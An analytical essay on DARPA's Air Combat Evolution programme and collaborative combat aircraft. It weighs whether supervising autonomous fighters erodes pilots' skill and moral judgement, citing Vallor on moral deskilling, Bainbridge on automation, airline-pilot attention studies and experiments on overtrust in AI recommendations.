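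The policy is also under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text annually thereafter, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied forces if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. The update was still pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had meanwhile approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, which would need further approval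 to become law.

Supporters of a faster process can point out that technology has changed a great deal since 2023, and that a yearly review could tighten the rules as easily as loosen them. But Gallego's concern about testing is well founded, because agents have only just begun to use real sensors in flight. They would still need testing even if a human approved each launch. A pilot approving a shot at an aircraft 40 miles away cannot identify the target by eye, and has to judge it from the same sensor data, and often the same software's classification, that led the agent to propose the shot.

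## Whether commanding autonomous aircraft builds or erodes skill and judgement

A pilot who has to judge a proposed missile shot from sensor data needs time to think and enough experience to notice when the data look wrong. DARPA's plan is meant to give pilots more time, but several critics of military automation think it would also deprive them of that experience.

DARPA's statements imply an argument for the new role that rests on four claims:

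1. Manoeuvring the aircraft takes up much of the pilot's attention.
2. An agent can take the manoeuvring over.
3. The pilot will spend the freed attention on which targets to attack, when to hold fire and how the wider battle is going.
4. Practice at those decisions will make the pilot better at them.

Experiments could settle both claims about manoeuvring and much of the claim about where pilots' attention goes. It is far harder to test whether practice builds judgement, because judgement develops over a career and people disagree about what good judgement is.

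### How much attention the flying takes

Flying takes most of a pilot's attention in a dogfight, but less of it in long-range combat. Hurley, a serving F-15 instructor pilot who spent a year at DARPA, writes in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (2026) that pilots in long-range combat are overloaded by reading many displays, following several radio channels and coordinating large formations, "often while continuing to fly their own aircraft". Hurley seems to treat flying as secondary to these other tasks.

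This complicates DARPA's argument, because an agent would free the most attention in a dogfight, which DARPA expects to be rare and which leaves little time to think about anything else, and the least at long range, where the pilot has the most to decide. A comparison with the agent on and off, which the L-29 experiments lacked, would therefore need to cover both kinds of fight.

The agent must also relieve the pilot of the work, not just be able to do it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance. They still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. In another study, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had many other tasks. The second result favours DARPA, since a fighter pilot in battle is extremely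 busy.

### Where the freed attention goes

The most direct evidence comes from airliners. In *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), 18 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator into New York. The pilots could let the flight computer plan the descent, or decide when to start down and set each altitude by hand. Every two minutes an experimenter asked what they were thinking about.

| Pilot's thoughts | Less automation | More automation |
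|---|---|---|
| The task at hand | 50% | 27% |
| The wider flight, such as planning ahead | 29% | 56% |
| Something unrelated to the flight | 21% | 18% |

With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the flight as a whole, which is roughly what DARPA hopes for. Their minds wandered no more than they did with less automation. But the pilots chose the level of automation themselves, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from pilots using the lower level. Pilots may prefer that level when they expect air traffic control to change the plan, so the situation could account for some of the difference.

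Pilots' minds wandered more when the flight was going well. Unrelated thoughts made up 21 percent of answers when the pilot was on course to meet the next altitude and speed restriction, and 7 percent when the pilot was about to miss it. In a follow-up described by UC Santa Barbara, pilots who were monitoring a flight reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time and missed a quarter of the events they were supposed to catch. A fighter pilot under attack is unlikely to be distracted in this way, but a battle manager might first spend hours on patrol with several uncrewed aircraft that are all working properly.

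Thinking about the wider battle is also different from thinking about restraint, but Davit Khachatryan, an expert on the law of war, connects the two in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025). The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including verifying the target and calling off an attack when doubt arises. If uncrewed wingmen draw the enemy's fire, a pilot who would otherwise be dodging missiles has time to check for civilians. On this account, CCAs could make lawful conduct easier.

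Commanders may use the attention that automation frees to give each pilot more drones to direct. On its program page, *Air Combat Evolution*, DARPA promises that one pilot can "increase lethality" by orchestrating multiple uncrewed aircraft. Suppose a pilot flying by hand has 30 seconds of each minute free to direct one drone. With an agent flying the jet, the pilot has 45 seconds free but directs four drones, so each gets about 11 seconds. The pilot has more time for directing drones overall, but over 60 percent less for decisions about each one.

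Khachatryan describes a legal problem, the "accountability paradox". The law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so better sensors and calmer cockpits raise the standard of care. A pilot with four drones could then face a stricter standard with less time to meet it. Khachatryan wants anyone who says that CCAs improve precautions to prove it in trials with jamming, decoys and civilian traffic, in which operators have to verify targets, recognise doubt and abort. In some trials, testers would make the system misclassify a target to see whether the operator notices. These trials would reveal much more about where pilots direct their attention than a record of where they look.

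Software may also take over some of the command work. Shephard Media's *DARPA selects Lockheed Martin for ACE programme* reports that the contractor Dynetics studied how human battle managers could work with an AI-based battle management system. If software proposes the targets and the plan, the pilot gets more practice at reviewing decisions than at making them.

### Vallor on moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that reviewing is a poor way to practise judgement. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she warned of moral deskilling, in which people lose the capacity for moral judgement because machines have taken over the practice that builds it, much as factory automation devalued machinists' skills. Like Aristotle, Vallor holds that people acquire virtues by exercising them. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance from an honest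 person, until they can see for themselves what honesty requires in an unfamiliar situation.

A soldier who decides whether to attack has to find out what is there, weigh it and choose. A supervisor of autonomous weapons approves or vetoes a choice the machine has already made, and may do so in a fraction of a second and for dozens of machines. Vallor suspects that such supervisors would have less discretion than air traffic controllers. Their work would exercise a narrower set of skills and so teach them less.

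Vallor then asks how anyone would become qualified to supervise. To overrule another's decision with authority, a person needs expertise in decisions of the same or a similar kind. That expertise comes from making such decisions, getting some wrong and hearing from people who know better. Once machines routinely make the decisions, nobody gets that practice. Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that machines might choose better than soldiers do, but still thinks it dangerous if no one in the chain of command can apply the rules with moral skill.

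One objection is that soldiers already make snap decisions with no time for moral reflection. Vallor replies that expertise lets people see the right course quickly, without working through principles.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's staff college, point out that deferring to a machine is a habit. An officer who accepts good recommendations every day is practising deference, even if each decision is better than the one the officer would have made. They also think that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) similarly expects soldiers to slacken and military ethics to fade over a longer period.

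Vallor's worry about moral deskilling applies only weakly to ACE, because deciding how hard to turn is hardly a moral decision and DARPA leaves the choice of target to the human. Automating the manoeuvring would cause moral deskilling only where flying involves moral choices, as when a pilot breaks off because the opponent is crippled and heading home. A battle manager studying a map would never face that choice. The worry applies more directly to collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) under broad orders, such as clearing an area of hostile aircraft, where the software may pick the targets.

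*Who is controlling whom?*, a paper on human control of AI in security, suggests reversing DARPA's hierarchy. The AI would supervise and the human would carry out lethal actions, so that the person who is morally responsible is also the one who acts. Otherwise, human supervisors risk becoming "moral scapegoats" for the machine's mistakes. In a close dogfight, reversing the roles would give up the speed that DARPA wanted from automation. It is more practical for a long-range missile shot, since software could check the pilot's decision and warn of a nearby airliner.

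### Replies to Vallor

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor treats military virtue as a special kind that people can learn only in war. If that were so, few soldiers would see enough war to learn it, and civilians would have no basis for judging their armed forces. Hovd takes up Vallor's own example, Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson had brought much of his moral skill to Vietnam from a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and from his time as a scout and an active churchgoer.

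Hovd is surely right that a battle manager will not forget that shooting down an airliner is wrong. But Thompson also had to realise what was happening, which he could see from above the village. A pilot who sees only symbols on a screen needs a trained sense of what the sensors may have missed, which a good upbringing does not supply. Hovd accepts that new technology may require new practical skills, and in her 2013 paper Vallor asks only for practice at similar decisions, so their views are closer than Hovd suggests. Hovd thinks that deskilling is more likely to come from changes in what military institutions can do than from individuals' lack of practice. For CCAs the institutional choices matter a great deal, because the Air Force will decide how many aircraft each pilot directs and how long a pilot has to approve a shot.

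Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that martial virtues still matter in remote warfare, and cite the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. This is a good answer to the fear that distance alone corrupts judgement. It is less relevant to automation, because a pilot who steers a drone and picks its target is still making the decision.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) also acknowledges that automation can build skill. Computers relieved many office workers of filing and copying and gave them more demanding work. Vallor considers it an empirical question whether a given technology deskills people. AI could point out morally important features of a battlefield, or show soldiers how well their decisions match their own standards of restraint. Vallor describes such possibilities as rich but so far underused.

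Pilots would probably learn most from supervising aircraft if they committed to a judgement before seeing the software's, and afterwards learned which was right. The debriefing after each flight is the obvious place for this. In Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, an Air Force officer says that post-flight analysis designed for engineers won't work for CCAs, and the service regards planning and debriefing as essential parts of the system. A debrief that covers only whether the aircraft carried out its commands would miss the chance to show pilots whether their own judgement was right.

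### Bainbridge on supervisors who lose their skills

Writing mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge observed that designers who automate a process usually leave a person to watch it and take over when it fails. But physical skills fade without use, especially the fine sense of how far and when to move a control, so an expert who has been monitoring for months may have become a novice again. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something unusual has gone wrong.

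Operators also need a feel for what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge notes that workers who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. A battle manager who switches from a map to a turning fight has a second or two to do the same. Airline pilots who seldom fly by hand tend to retain their ability to control the aircraft better than their ability to work out where it is and what comes next, so fighter pilots may also find the mental part of a takeover harder than the flying.

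For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response instead of human skill. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. A head-on pass between two jets happens this fast, so better dogfighting practice would seldom save the pilot. It would help with slower mistakes, such as when an agent wins one fight but uses up the speed and height it needs for the next.

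Her most troubling observation for ACE is that the people who supervised the automated plants of 1983 had once run them by hand, and were "riding on" skills that their successors would never have. In its launch statement, DARPA likewise planned to have experienced instructor pilots sit in the autonomous aircraft and watch the agents closely. This worked. When Shield AI's agent closed in too fast, pilots recognised the danger because they had dogfought themselves. The first battle managers will also be experienced fighter pilots, so early trials could go well and still be a poor guide to how the arrangement will work in 20 years.

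### The training problem in DARPA's own argument

According to the same statement, young pilots learn to dogfight because dogfighting is "a crucible where pilot performance and trust can be refined". If that is the main value of dogfighting, and agents take it over, future battle managers may miss the training that prepared their predecessors.

Handing dogfights to an autonomous agent would not necessarily erode pilots' skill and judgement. Dogfights in war are so rare that nearly all dogfighting is already practice, and an agent that took over only in combat would remove almost none of it. Pilots would lose that practice only if their air force stopped teaching dogfighting. But flying hours are expensive, and a squadron might struggle to justify using them on something that software does in combat.

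The danger also depends on what dogfighting teaches. Air University's *Modernizing 5th Gen Fighter Pilot Training* considers performance under stress the hardest fundamental to quantify. A pilot may hit the target with 100 bombs out of 100 when nothing else is happening, but fewer with a deadline, bad weather and an enemy. The size of the drop measures how well the pilot performs under stress. If dogfighting is useful mainly because it is stressful, a command exercise with jammed radios and missing aircraft might work as well. But the exercise would be a poor substitute if dogfighting teaches pilots how a fight develops and what a jet can do in it.

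Trust between pilots is harder to replace. Hurley describes a flight lead who sends a wingman after a group of enemy aircraft and stops thinking about that group. Pilots learn to rely on each other this way through years of shared flights, briefings and debriefs. When DARPA puts an agent through dogfight training in the pilot's place, the pilot can learn how reliable the agent is but doesn't get that practice working with it.

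### Simulators, manual flying and command courses

Simulators are the cheapest way to train pilots to command autonomous aircraft. Hurley quotes a 2024 report to Congress in which Air Force officials said that training with collaborative combat aircraft would take place virtually, so that the aircraft would fly less and cost less to maintain. Hurley calls simulators necessary but insufficient, because real flights produce faults and surprises that nobody thought to program. A Navy tactics instructor makes a similar case in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*. Bainbridge also pointed out that no one can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies.

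Vallor doubts that simulators have high enough moral stakes to build virtue. The same doubt applies to live exercises, where nobody dies either. Simulators have one large advantage for practising decisions about force, because a pilot can face 50 doubtful targets in a week and learn the truth about each one the same day. Bainbridge held that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Pilots seldom get quick feedback in real long-range fights.

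Air forces could also keep teaching pilots to dogfight by hand. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, and the switch in the VENOM F-16s would make this easy. The drawback is that this training costs money. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Automation may therefore not save an air force money on training.

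A third reply is that command skill comes from somewhere else. Retired Major General Sears, formerly a deputy head of Air Force training, says in IDGA's *How CCA Will Transform Military Flight Training* that pilots develop the skills needed for CCAs as they qualify to lead a flight and then to command a mission. In the interview itself, published by IQPC, he says the real challenge is preparing pilots to plan and command complex formations. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* goes further, proposing that command centres direct CCAs on missions that depend on massing forces and that pilots remain in charge where the plan must change quickly.

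This reply is plausible, but the careers Sears describes cannot prove it, because everyone who reaches mission command has already learned to dogfight. A better test would compare fighter pilots with the Air Force's air battle managers, who direct aircraft by radar and radio and need not be pilots, on the same simulated CCA missions. If the battle managers did as well, learning to dogfight would look unnecessary. If they did worse only when an aircraft reached its performance limits, instructors would know which part of the old training to keep.

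Hurley would also protect pilots by having planners settle, before take-off, how much risk the mission may accept and whether a CCA may depart from its planned timing, so that these decisions do not burden the pilot in the air. But this would also take away decisions on which pilots could practise. Vallor notes that legalistic templates and decision trees can deskill soldiers even without AI. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge, adds that designers tend to treat human variability as a fault, although their systems depend on it in practice. Hurley's own example of good judgement is a mission commander who sees that the plan no longer fits and changes it.

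### The virtual second-seater

Soon after the 2020 contest, Christopher Bassler of CSBA proposed that AI should become a "virtual second-seater". In a two-seat fighter, the pilot in front traditionally flies while a weapon systems officer behind runs the sensors and weapons. Despite the name, the AI would navigate and do the complex flying, and the human would take on a role more like the weapon systems officer's.

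The human would keep the sensors and weapons, set priorities and direct other aircraft. Bassler compares this role to a platoon leader's, with the human overseeing a flight and AI controlling the smaller groups within it. The proposal does not specify who approves each shot, or whether the human should still be able to take over the flying.

In theory, this is nearly the same division of labour as in ACE, but Bassler is more explicit about how it would change the profession. Air forces would select pilots more for their ability to absorb information and make decisions, and less for quick reactions and tolerance of g-forces. Learning to fly would take less specialised training, and command training would start much earlier in a career.

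Starting command training early is a good way to give future battle managers practice. The rest of the plan would create the problem Bainbridge described, because the supervisors it produced would never have been good at the task they supervise. It also assumes that the human commands from a safe position. In DARPA's version, the battle manager's own jet may be in the dogfight, so tolerance of g-forces would still matter. Bassler wants the software to learn from its human operator through regular debriefs, but operators selected and trained this way would have steadily less to teach it about flying.

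Hurley would probably also object to comparing the software to a human second-seater, because a second-seater shares responsibility for what the crew does and software cannot. Hurley therefore rejects the popular term human-machine "teaming" in favour of "augmentation", in which the machine extends what a person can do and the person remains solely responsible.

### Trust, attention and moral judgement

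A pilot who is formally responsible for autonomous aircraft, and whose trust in them is well calibrated, may still lack good judgement. Discussions of ACE often use "trust" to mean three separate things, each of which needs its own test.

| | What it means for a pilot | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Relying on the agent when failure would be costly | Make the agent better or worse and see whether reliance follows |
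| Attention | Noticing what the agent is doing | Insert errors and time how long the pilot takes to spot them |
| Moral judgement | Deciding well whether to use force, and for good reasons | Present doubtful targets and ask the pilot to justify firing or holding fire |

Suppose software correctly identifies a hostile transport aircraft and proposes a shot. One pilot knows how reliable the software is, checks the sensor data carefully and approves the shot without considering whether the transport is carrying wounded soldiers. This pilot trusts the software appropriately and pays attention, but shows poor moral judgement. Another pilot considers whether there are wounded on board but hasn't noticed that the software switched targets ten seconds ago. ACE's published experiments would have a fair chance of detecting the second pilot's inattention, but they had no measure that would detect the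 first pilot's poor moral judgement.

Moral judgement can be measured to some extent. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises. The cadets then faced an imaginary war and chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human were almost equally persuasive.

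Changing one's mind on advice can be reasonable, and there was no control group of cadets who answered twice without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. But the advice contained no new facts, only a recommendation about which consideration to put first, and about half of the cadets followed it. Researchers studying trust might have recorded this as healthy reliance on a familiar teammate.

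A drone-warfare simulation in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* separates deference from judgement more clearly. Participants first decided whether an ambiguous image showed enemies or civilians. An AI agent then agreed or disagreed at random, though participants did not know it was random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The first answer showed each person's unaided judgement, and changing it to match the AI showed deference, because the feedback carried no information. A CCA simulator could test pilots the same way every year. If their unaided answers got worse as they gained command experience, that would be direct evidence of the deskilling Vallor fears.
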